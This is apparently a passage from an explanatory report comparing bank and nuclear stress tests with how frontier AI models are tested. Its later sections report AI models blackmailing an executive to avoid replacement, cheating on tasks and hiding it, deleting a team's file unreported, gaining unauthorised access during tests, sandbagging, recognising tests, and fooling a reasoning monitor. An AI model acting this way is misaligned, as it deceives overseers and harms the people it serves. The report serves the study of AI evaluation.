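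Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate to back the same bill. Within days, Amodei published his plan to slow down. But it is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Sanders already favoured regulation, the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed people since July, and Amodei may have started his essay well before then. Earlier warnings from researchers who left AI companies, including Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had attracted attention but had not led to a federal law.

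Resigning also has drawbacks, because the company loses someone who might have objected to its next bad decision and the employee loses access to new information. An employee who reports a specific breach to a regulator can stay. The regulator can then check, for example, whether the company skipped a test that its framework required, whereas a general accusation of "gambling with our lives" doesn't describe an offence to investigate.

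Employees need legal protection to make such reports. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company stopped doing this after journalists exposed it. California's Senate Bill 53 now forbids large developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires them to let these staff report one internally and anonymously. These protections would be more effective if they covered every employee, because an engineer outside the safety team may be the first to see a problem.

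### How protesters helped end open-air nuclear tests

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. In the United States, families posted their children's milk teeth to researchers in St Louis, who found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in them. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women left their homes and jobs for a day to protest. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

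Protest was only one cause of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both superpowers, and each could detect the other's open-air nuclear tests without sending inspectors. AI campaigners have fewer of these advantages.

| What helped | Nuclear tests | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that people could see | Radioactivity in milk and in children's teeth | Cyberattacks and lost jobs are visible, but a system that hides its aims is not |
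| A precise demand | No tests in the open air | Often just "slow down" |
| An easy way to check | Instruments abroad detected each explosion | Governments can find large data centres but not see what the chips are doing |
| Leaders with their own reasons to agree | Both had come close to nuclear war | Some company heads want a slowdown, but Trump fears losing the lead to China |

The treaty also fell well short of removing the danger of nuclear war. The two sides could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty did not ban them, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The Soviet arsenal grew for another two decades. Much of the public lost interest once the fallout was gone. An AI movement could win a similar victory, such as a law against job losses or noisy data centres, and lose its supporters before it had reduced the risk of extinction.

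### Does asking the public to act shift the blame?

People have good reason to be suspicious when a powerful company asks them to take responsibility. In the 2000s the oil company BP popularised the "carbon footprint", which encouraged people to think about their own driving and heating instead of its oil. AI companies could do something similar by telling users to check a chatbot's answers. Li and colleagues think some of their participants placed "undue responsibility" on users, given how little companies disclose about their models' limits. Even careful users could not stop a misaligned model from escaping its developer's computers. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered affected people among the least responsible, because those people have so little influence.

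Companies and governments often do nothing until the public pressures them. Shell and the nuclear powers changed their behavior under pressure, and OpenAI dropped its agreements only after bad publicity. If everyone waited for the people in charge to act, the least careful companies would benefit most.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the ability to prevent a harm with blame for it. A passer-by who sees a fire should call the fire brigade, but the person who started it is still to blame. Similarly, citizens can have a modest duty to demand rules for AI, in proportion to their time and influence, while developers and legislators remain answerable for a disaster. Blame would shift to citizens only if officials could say that voters never asked them to act. They can't now, because 86 per cent of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies,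 even if these slowed development.

Campaigns are also more useful when they ask people to contact a legislator, which puts pressure on someone with power, than when they ask people to use AI more carefully, which changes neither who has power nor how great the danger is.

### When pressure produces bad policy

After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, large protests helped persuade the German government to close its reactors early. Power companies burned more coal to replace them. The economist Stephen Jarvis and two colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, far more than the reactors were likely to kill. The protesters wanted people to be safer, but more people died because the government replaced the danger the public feared most with a less dramatic one.

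Public pressure over AI could go wrong in similar ways. If a town blocks a data centre, the company may simply build it in the next state, with no effect on how fast anyone trains models. If a country halts its own developers, less careful ones abroad might take the lead. Politicians in a hurry might also pass a law that sounds strong but provides no inspectors to enforce it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters considered AI risks more likely and more damaging than 120 AI researchers did, and wanted slower progress. The survey could not determine which group was closer to the truth, and the researchers may have reasons to play down risks they help create. The public's demands are moderate on most points, since it prefers a slowdown to a halt and wants independent standards. Voters are well placed to insist that independent testers examine frontier models and have the power to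 stop dangerous ones, but much less well placed to choose the tests or thresholds. If a law passed during a wave of public anger fixed those details, it would be hard to correct as the technology changed.

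## What is a stress test, and what have banks learned from theirs?

Independent testers can protect the public only if their tests reveal real dangers. Engineers, bank regulators and nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with severe tests, including some that failed badly.

### Three ways to test a wing

*Limit testing* means raising the load on a system until it fails, to find its margin of safety. Aviation rules require an airliner's wings to carry 1.5 times the greatest load engineers expect in service. In January 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at 1.54 times that load.

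A *stress test* checks how a system holds up under a severe but plausible scenario. Engineers might assume that an aircraft loses an engine in a violent storm, and work out whether it could still land. They don't have to break anything, but they learn only about that scenario, not about ice or a fire in the hold.

A *reverse stress test* starts from failure and works back to what could cause it. Aircraft engineers, for example, would assume that a wing has come off and list everything that could lead to this, such as a crack nobody noticed or a mechanic's mistake. This helps them find dangers they would not have thought to put in a scenario.

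### How a bank stress test works

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a crisis. Banks lend out money that comes mostly from depositors and other lenders. The rest comes from the bank's owners and is called *capital*, and it absorbs losses. Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion, of which $90 billion came from depositors and $10 billion is capital. It can lose $10 billion and still repay its depositors in full.

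1. *Scenario.* The regulator describes a deep recession. In the US Federal Reserve's scenario for 2026, unemployment reaches 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property loses 39 per cent of its value, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).
2. *Projected losses.* The bank hands over data on its loans, and the regulator uses a statistical model to estimate how many borrowers would default. Say the bank would lose $8 billion on loans and earn $2 billion from its other business.
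3. *Remaining capital.* The bank would have 10 − 8 + 2 = $4 billion left.
4. *Pass mark.* If the regulator requires 5 per cent, as the Federal Reserve did in the early 2010s, the bank needs $5 billion and fails.
5. *Forced correction.* The bank has to find another $1 billion, by selling new shares or by paying less to its shareholders.

Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has used stress test results to set each large bank's capital requirement, so a bank with larger projected losses must hold more capital.

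### Why the tests of 2009 worked

In early 2009 investors could not tell which American banks were close to failure, so they distrusted nearly all of them. The government tested the 19 largest and published each bank's results in May. Ten had to raise a total of about $75 billion, and nine of them did so without new public money. The government was also using other rescue measures at the time, but Frame, Gerardi and Willen note in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that most observers found the tests credible and thought they had reduced uncertainty about the banks.

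The 2009 tests were credible partly because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to support any bank that was unable to raise enough capital from investors. The law professor Kathryn Judge considers this money critical. She explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that regulators hesitate to reveal that a bank is weak unless they can contain the fallout, because the news could itself bring the bank down. With the money available, regulators could examine the banks rigorously and publish what they found.

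European regulators ran tests in 2010 and 2011 without a common fund of this kind, and assumed only mild losses on government bonds. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July 2010, four months before the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and collapsed that October.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

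Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created, buy and guarantee American mortgages. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, required them to pass a stress test every quarter. Three economists, including the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that companies that passed the test had "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies passed it for 24 quarters in a row. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took them over.

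Frame, Gerardi and Willen, who worked at Federal Reserve banks, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They found that the regulator had fitted its model to mortgages from 1979 to 1997 and never updated it, although lending changed a great deal. In data from before 2000, borrowers with deposits below 10 per cent were about four times as likely to default as those with deposits above 40 per cent. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted.

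The regulator's worst case was also milder than what happened. It assumed that house prices would rise slightly for two and a half years and then fall by 11 per cent, but they fell by 18 per cent. The test also covered only mortgages that the companies already held. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them.

Frame and colleagues calculated when better versions of the test would have shown that the companies needed more capital than the legal minimum.

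| Version of the test | When it would have raised the alarm |
|---|---|
| As the regulator ran it | Third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed |
| Model updated every quarter with recent mortgages | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated model with credit scores, missing paperwork and local unemployment added | Near the end of 2007 |
| The same, with the fall in house prices that really happened | Third quarter of 2006 |

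Two years' warning would have been valuable, but the last version relies on hindsight, since there was no record of such a large national fall in house prices. Both companies would have passed even the best version in 2005. Frame and colleagues do not regard the mild scenario as proof that the test was flawed, because making the companies safe against every imaginable crash might cost more than it was worth.

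The study puts the rescue at $187.5 billion. The companies' present regulator, FHFA (2023), gives a total of $191.5 billion, which includes about $4 billion more that they needed for the end of 2017. The Treasury has recovered its money. By July 2020 the companies had paid it just over $301 billion in dividends (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

The regulator had reasons to leave its model unchanged. The law required it to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, so every important change required a long public procedure. The regulator also depended on Congress for its annual budget, and the two companies spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. An AI regulator that needed yearly funding and supervised rich, well-connected developers would face the same pressure.

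### Why regulators kept the details secret

The credit-rating agencies failed in the same crisis. Sellers chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. Banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and knew a good deal about how the agencies' models worked, so they could adjust a bundle until as much of it as possible earned the top rating. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

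AI developers could benefit from the same weaknesses. They hire their own auditors under the White House accord, and a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them well without making it any safer.

Banks cannot choose a more lenient tester than the Federal Reserve, and for years the Fed kept important details of its models secret. Suppose its model projected losses of 5 per cent on hotel loans and 8 per cent on office loans, when both would lose 8 per cent. A bank that knew this could switch from office loans to hotel loans and hold less capital without becoming safer. If every bank did so, a slump in tourism could make them all fail at once.

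The banks complained that they could not plan for or challenge a requirement that came from a hidden model. In December 2024 their trade associations sued for a say in the models and scenarios (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, agreed with much of the complaint. She said that results had swung unreasonably from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

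In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its stress test models for comment. On 30 September 2026 its board voted 6–1 to seek comment on models and scenarios every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts in 2028, and the Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, according to a report on a Chinese financial news site (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

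Michael Barr, the governor who voted against, had warned in a speech that full openness could let banks "game the results", as Orrick (2025) reports. He also expected public consultation to slow the tests down. He argues in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) that this was already happening, because the board had frozen capital requirements until 2027 while it considered the comments. The June 2026 results therefore had no effect on how much capital banks had to hold, as Campbell (2026) explains in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*.

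The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports Barr, because their regulator's published model went out of date. But outsiders can find mistakes in a published model. The Federal Reserve also has more freedom to change its models than that regulator had, partly because it does not depend on Congress for its budget. AI testers could publish their methods and pass marks but keep the questions secret and replace them often.

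### Dangers outside the scenario

In February 2023 the Federal Reserve published a stress test scenario in which interest rates fell. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed the next month, after rising rates cut the value of its bonds and its frightened depositors withdrew their money. The bank was not yet due for its first test, but that scenario would not have exposed its main weakness anyway.

Regulators can reduce this problem by using several scenarios or a reverse stress test. In its 2026 reverse stress test, the European Central Bank specified a loss equal to three percentage points of capital and asked banks which geopolitical events could cause it.

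Most tests also examine each bank separately, so they miss what happens when many firms react to the same shock. Banque de France and the Bank of England's *System-wide stress testing* (2026) describes exercises in which banks, insurers and investment funds all report what they would do in the same crisis, and the regulators combine the answers. In the first British exercise, firms generally overestimated how much new short-term credit they could get. A plan to borrow can work for one firm but fail when everyone tries it on the same day. Similarly, each of the 300 grid operators in the blackout example might plan to call in engineers from the same contractor.

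### Europe's nuclear plants after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, whose defences were designed for waves of less than 6 metres. The water flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down. The European Union then organised stress tests of its own reactors, more than 130 in all. Operators examined their plants, national regulators reviewed the results, and teams from other countries checked the regulators' work.

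The operators had to assume that protections failed one after another, however unlikely this seemed. If a plant lost its outside power supply and then its diesel generators, they had to work out how many hours would pass before the fuel was damaged and what the staff could do in that time. They also looked for "cliff edges", where slightly worse conditions lead to a far worse outcome. For example, a flood might do no harm until it rises a few centimetres above the floor of the generator room.

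The European Commission concluded in 2012 that no reactor had to close but that nearly all needed improvements. At four reactors, staff would have had less than an hour to restore safety after losing all power or cooling. The Commission estimated that the improvements would cost 10 to 25 billion euros. It could not order them itself, so the effect of the tests depended on each country's regulator.

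### The same steps for AI

| Element | Bank stress test | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A deep recession | A model tries to copy itself to outside computers, or a terrorist asks it for help |
| Projected losses | Dollars | Deaths, damage and loss of control, with no common unit |
| Capital | The owners' money | None |
| Pass mark | A minimum share of capital | A threshold in a safety framework, or a maximum probability of disaster |
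| Forced correction | Raise capital | Retrain, restrict or withdraw the model |
| Public support | $700 billion in 2009 | Emergency powers, and ways to manage without the model |

Judge's point about public money applies to the last row. A government that found a serious fault in a model used by thousands of hospitals might hesitate to announce it if the hospitals could not work without the model. Fallback plans would therefore also help testers report faults honestly.

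It is hard to set one pass mark for an AI stress test because the results have no common unit. A regulator can add up a bank's losses on mortgages and credit cards, but it cannot add up a model's tendency to deceive users and its skill at designing pathogens. Expected deaths could be a common unit, but the regulator would need to know the probability of each disaster, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

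AI has no equivalent of bank capital, and this matters even more. Capital absorbs losses of any kind, so a bank that has prepared for a property crash is also better protected against a pandemic. No amount of money could make up for extinction, and AI safeguards are much more specific than capital. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, does not stop a model from copying itself.

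The nuclear stress tests are a better guide for AI, because a reactor's safety also depends on particular barriers. AI testers could assume that a model's filters fail, then the monitoring, then the controls that keep it inside its test environment. At each step, they would estimate how long the staff had before they could no longer control the model. They could do this without agreeing on how likely each failure was, although they would still have to guess what a highly capable system could do.

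AI stress tests would also have far less history to work from. The mortgage regulator based its worst case on a regional crisis in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in the 1980s, and still misjudged the next crisis. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems permanently escaping human control. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face can suggest scenarios, but they involved less capable systems than the ones people fear most. AI tests could also become outdated within months, while the mortgage model took years to become outdated.

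Finally, a frontier model may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Bankers can adapt their lending to a test, but a borrower who cannot pay will default whether or not the bank is being tested, and a wing bends the same way in a laboratory as in a storm. Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training a model on the answers, but the model could still detect that a question looks like a test.

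## How are AI models stress-tested, and what can the tests show?

AI testers try to find out what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold. For the update agent in the blackout example, a *capability test* would measure whether the agent had the skill to disable a safety system. A *propensity test* would put a safety system in the agent's way and count how often the agent disabled it. In a *safeguard test*, testers would assume that the agent tried to disable the system and check whether its limited permissions stopped it.

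An AI agent could cause a power cut only if it had the skill, tried to do it, and got past the barrier meant to stop it. Developers can test each of these conditions, and they need a reassuring result from only one test, as long as that result is reliable. They used to depend mostly on capability tests, because a weak model could do little harm whatever its tendencies. As models become more capable, developers have to depend more on testing what a model tends to do and whether it can get past the barrier.

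### What a model can do

METR, the non-profit that studied the pace of research at Anthropic, measures a model's skill by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large collection, mostly of software work. An AI agent then attempts the tasks. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of a task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Such a curve has the form

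chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *t* is the time an expert needs and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's "time horizon", *h*, is the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1, the agent will complete 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier had a horizon of about five hours. A short time horizon can support a safety case. If an escape would take a skilled team a month, an agent with a one-hour horizon almost certainly could not do it.

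Scores can be too high because models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those, the success rate was 26.1 per cent. Strict warnings cut the share of runs with cheating from 33 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more when warned. A score that is too low because the model held back is more dangerous than an inflated one, which at least makes a developer more cautious.

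### What a model tends to do

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a propensity test of 16 models from several developers. Each model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, usually with a harmless business goal. The emails it read showed that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In 96 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

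The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few ways to protect itself other than blackmail, and the emails contained little besides the threat and the affair. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The experiment showed that models from competing companies would blackmail someone under some conditions, but it gave almost no evidence of how often those conditions arise.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether training could reduce deception in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They trained the models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, then ran 26 tests unlike the training material and counted "covert actions", such as withholding important information from a user. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. However, after training, the models' reasoning also included more remarks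 about possibly being in a test. When the researchers edited such remarks out of a model's reasoning, covert actions became more common, so part of the improvement probably came from recognising the test.

Developers now publish many such results in "system cards", their reports on new models. Anthropic has reported that Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical, and that Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' login details. But each company chooses the tests for its own system card, so models from different companies are hard to compare.

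At the start of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of AI models. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with 25 scenarios and 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

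| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The ranking near the top is uncertain, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But chance cannot explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent, and Google's newer model did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so developers can reduce cheating. Gray Swan keeps its questions private and pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

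Small changes in wording can change such results completely. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that it was being tested on "your ability to play chess" against a very strong program. Astra secretly used a chess program of its own in all 20 attempts. When the instructions also defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, Astra did this in none of five attempts. A model with tools could reasonably have misunderstood the first instruction, but Astra also never disclosed what it had done. A cheating rate therefore applies to a model under particular instructions, and a customer who words tasks less carefully than Gray Swan may see a different rate.

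### Whether the safeguards hold

Gray Swan also runs contests in which members of the public try to make models break their rules. It relaunched them in October with $300,000 in prize money, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). In the contest of 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to models whose names they did not know. They succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8 per cent of attempts. The most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, broke its rules in 0.3 per cent of attempts, and the least resistant did so in 11.4 per cent.

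A failure rate of 0.3 per cent sounds safe, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be

1 − 0.997<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 95 per cent

Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, but a filter that stops one version of a request may stop every similar version. About three-quarters of the contestants never succeeded. A developer can also close the account of someone who has made hundreds of suspicious requests, which this kind of contest does not test. But a well-funded group could spend far longer than 12 days trying.

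The tracker applies the same method to weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4 per cent of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent with biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. These rates do not measure how much a successful attacker would gain, so a safety case also needs a capability test, such as a trial with novices, to find out whether the answers would help.

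### Tests that did harm

To measure a model's full ability, testers often switch off its safeguards and give it powerful tools. Under these conditions, a weakness in the test environment can lead to the kind of accident that the test was meant to prevent.

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, also during cybersecurity tests. In August a British government evaluation found that agents based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception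 during safety tests*.

Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These are sensible precautions, but any test of whether a very capable system can escape gives it some opportunity to do so. Testers can reduce the danger by trying each test environment with weaker models first.

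Testers can also monitor models while a test is running. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 incidents from METR's own capability tests. No agent in any of the listed incidents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But when Anthropic tried new monitors on its own incidents, one that read the models' reasoning missed the most serious case, because Claude Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

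Anthropic's usual pre-release tests had not revealed that its models might behave so badly. The company later built a simulation of the most serious incident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The earlier tests had missed this behaviour because none had given a model both mixed signs about whether the situation was real and a task it could not complete within the rules.

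### How many clean runs show that a failure is rare?

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them pass without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ *n*, the testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures, which is what ruling out a higher rate "with 95 per cent confidence" means. The approximation is poor when there are very few attempts. For Hoang's five clean attempts it gives 60 per cent, but the exact limit is 45 per cent.

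| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Possible failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

Three million runs are practical for short questions but not for long tasks. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. At 10 hours each, three million runs would take 30 million hours, or about four months with 10,000 copies of the model running continuously. The developer would have to repeat the runs after any retraining that could change the model's behaviour.

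Most failures would be minor, but suppose any single one could lead to a widespread loss of control. Wasil and colleagues suggested limiting the probability of that outcome to 1 in 100,000. If people used the model a billion times, the failure rate would have to stay below 1 in 100 trillion per use. To show this, a developer would need 300 trillion test runs without a failure, which is more than anyone could do. Further safeguards make the problem more manageable, because a failure would then lead to disaster only if the safeguards failed too.

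The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five models took forbidden shortcuts in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, and that they called this wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards. The institute used an AI monitor to find the cheating. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

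To measure how hard such cheating is to find, researchers at Meta collected 169 logs of AI agents doing research. The typical log contained one cheating command among hundreds of others. According to 杨's *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (2026), the best AI checker scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many cheating commands it found with how many of its alarms were correct. If a checker misses a third of all failures, the number of clean runs needed rises from three million to 4.5 million. Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids the problem by planting loopholes in the tasks and using a program to detect when a model exploits them. The count is then reliable for the planted loopholes, but not for any others the model finds.

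Finally, the runs have to be independent. If a tester reached three million runs by repeating 25 scenarios 120,000 times each, they would learn precisely how the model behaves in those 25 scenarios, but not how it behaves in others.

### When real use differs from the test

Even three million varied and carefully checked runs are evidence only about situations like those in the test. Suppose 99 per cent of real tasks resemble the test, and the model fails on one in a million of them. The other 1 per cent are of a kind nobody thought to test, and there it fails once in a thousand. The overall rate is

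0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million, 11 times the rate in the test. Almost all of the failures come from the untested 1 per cent. More runs of the old test would not reveal them.

For example, Anthropic scanned about 481 million of its records after the incidents, mainly of tests and training runs, and found nothing as severe as the four incidents, which consisted of seven runs. A random sample of three million of these records would have had a 96 per cent chance of containing none of the seven. The failure was rare in the records because the situation that led to it was rare. When Anthropic recreated that situation, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 80 per cent of runs.

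Testers therefore learn more from searching for new situations than from repeating familiar ones. They can run reverse stress tests and add every real incident to their tests, as Anthropic has done with these. A developer can release a model to a few customers first and watch how real use differs from the tests. None of these methods gives a probability for situations nobody has imagined, and many such situations will arise when hundreds of millions of people use a model.

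### Models that recognise tests or hide their skills

A model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested could pass any number of tests. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This does not prove that the belief caused the difference, because the researchers did not control what the model wrote. OpenAI and Apollo Research's experiment is better evidence of a cause, because the researchers changed the model's remarks about whether it was being tested.

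A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. In the recreated incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped on the real internet, so Anthropic is unsure how worrying the 30 per cent is. But Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated when they were real. When Anthropic replayed that incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model said real harm was more likely but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

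Testers have several ways to deal with models that recognise tests. They can build tests from records of real work, which leaves fewer clues that the model is being tested. They can change one clue at a time, as Anthropic did, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In 2025 Anthropic also weakened the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being in a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This method does not depend on deceiving the model, but it works only if researchers have found the right signals. Embedded evaluators can look for further evidence in a model's training and its use inside the company.

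A model could undermine a capability test by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call "sandbagging". If it hid its skill at hacking, for example, it could get a lower risk rating and weaker safeguards. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the request contained a password, and then tried to recover the skill without the password. Training on a few good examples of the task was often enough to recover it fully. This is encouraging for tasks where people can supply good examples, but nobody could do so for a skill that exceeds all human ability.

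### Capabilities that outgrow the tests

A capability test can rule out a danger only if the model fails part of it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that by January 2026 METR had expanded its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 soon solved more than 80 per cent of the whole collection. With so few failures, METR could say only that the model's time horizon was probably between 5.3 and 66 hours. The upper end matters most for safety, because an agent that can do 66 hours of expert work is much more dangerous than one that can do five.

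Anthropic had the same difficulty with the tests it used to show that a model was below a dangerous level of ability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests and Anthropic instead relied on a survey of 16 of its staff. Staff opinions are useful, but these staff worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

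METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. These results are some of the best available evidence that AI cannot yet do all of AI research alone. But people have to grade such tasks by hand and may disagree about the grades.

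Long tasks are also expensive. Suppose testers want 50 tasks that each take 160 hours, or about a month of work, and pay three experts to attempt each one to measure how long it takes. That would require 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of one person's work. Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, as Cotra notes, but with recent models they have doubled about every four months. At the faster pace, horizons would grow from 12 hours to 160 in about 15 months, and the new tasks would then be nearly as uninformative as the old ones.

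Researchers can partly replace such tests by observing what models do in real work, as METR did at Anthropic. Real work does not run out of difficult problems, but it reveals what a model can do only after people have given the model the opportunity to do it, which is late to discover a dangerous ability.

### Systems that nobody could safely test

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that better testing cannot solve the most important problem. While an AI system is too weak to overpower humanity, engineers can watch it fail, find out why and repair it. Once a system could overpower humanity, they argue, its first serious failure would kill everyone, so engineers would have to get it right using only what they had learned from weaker systems.

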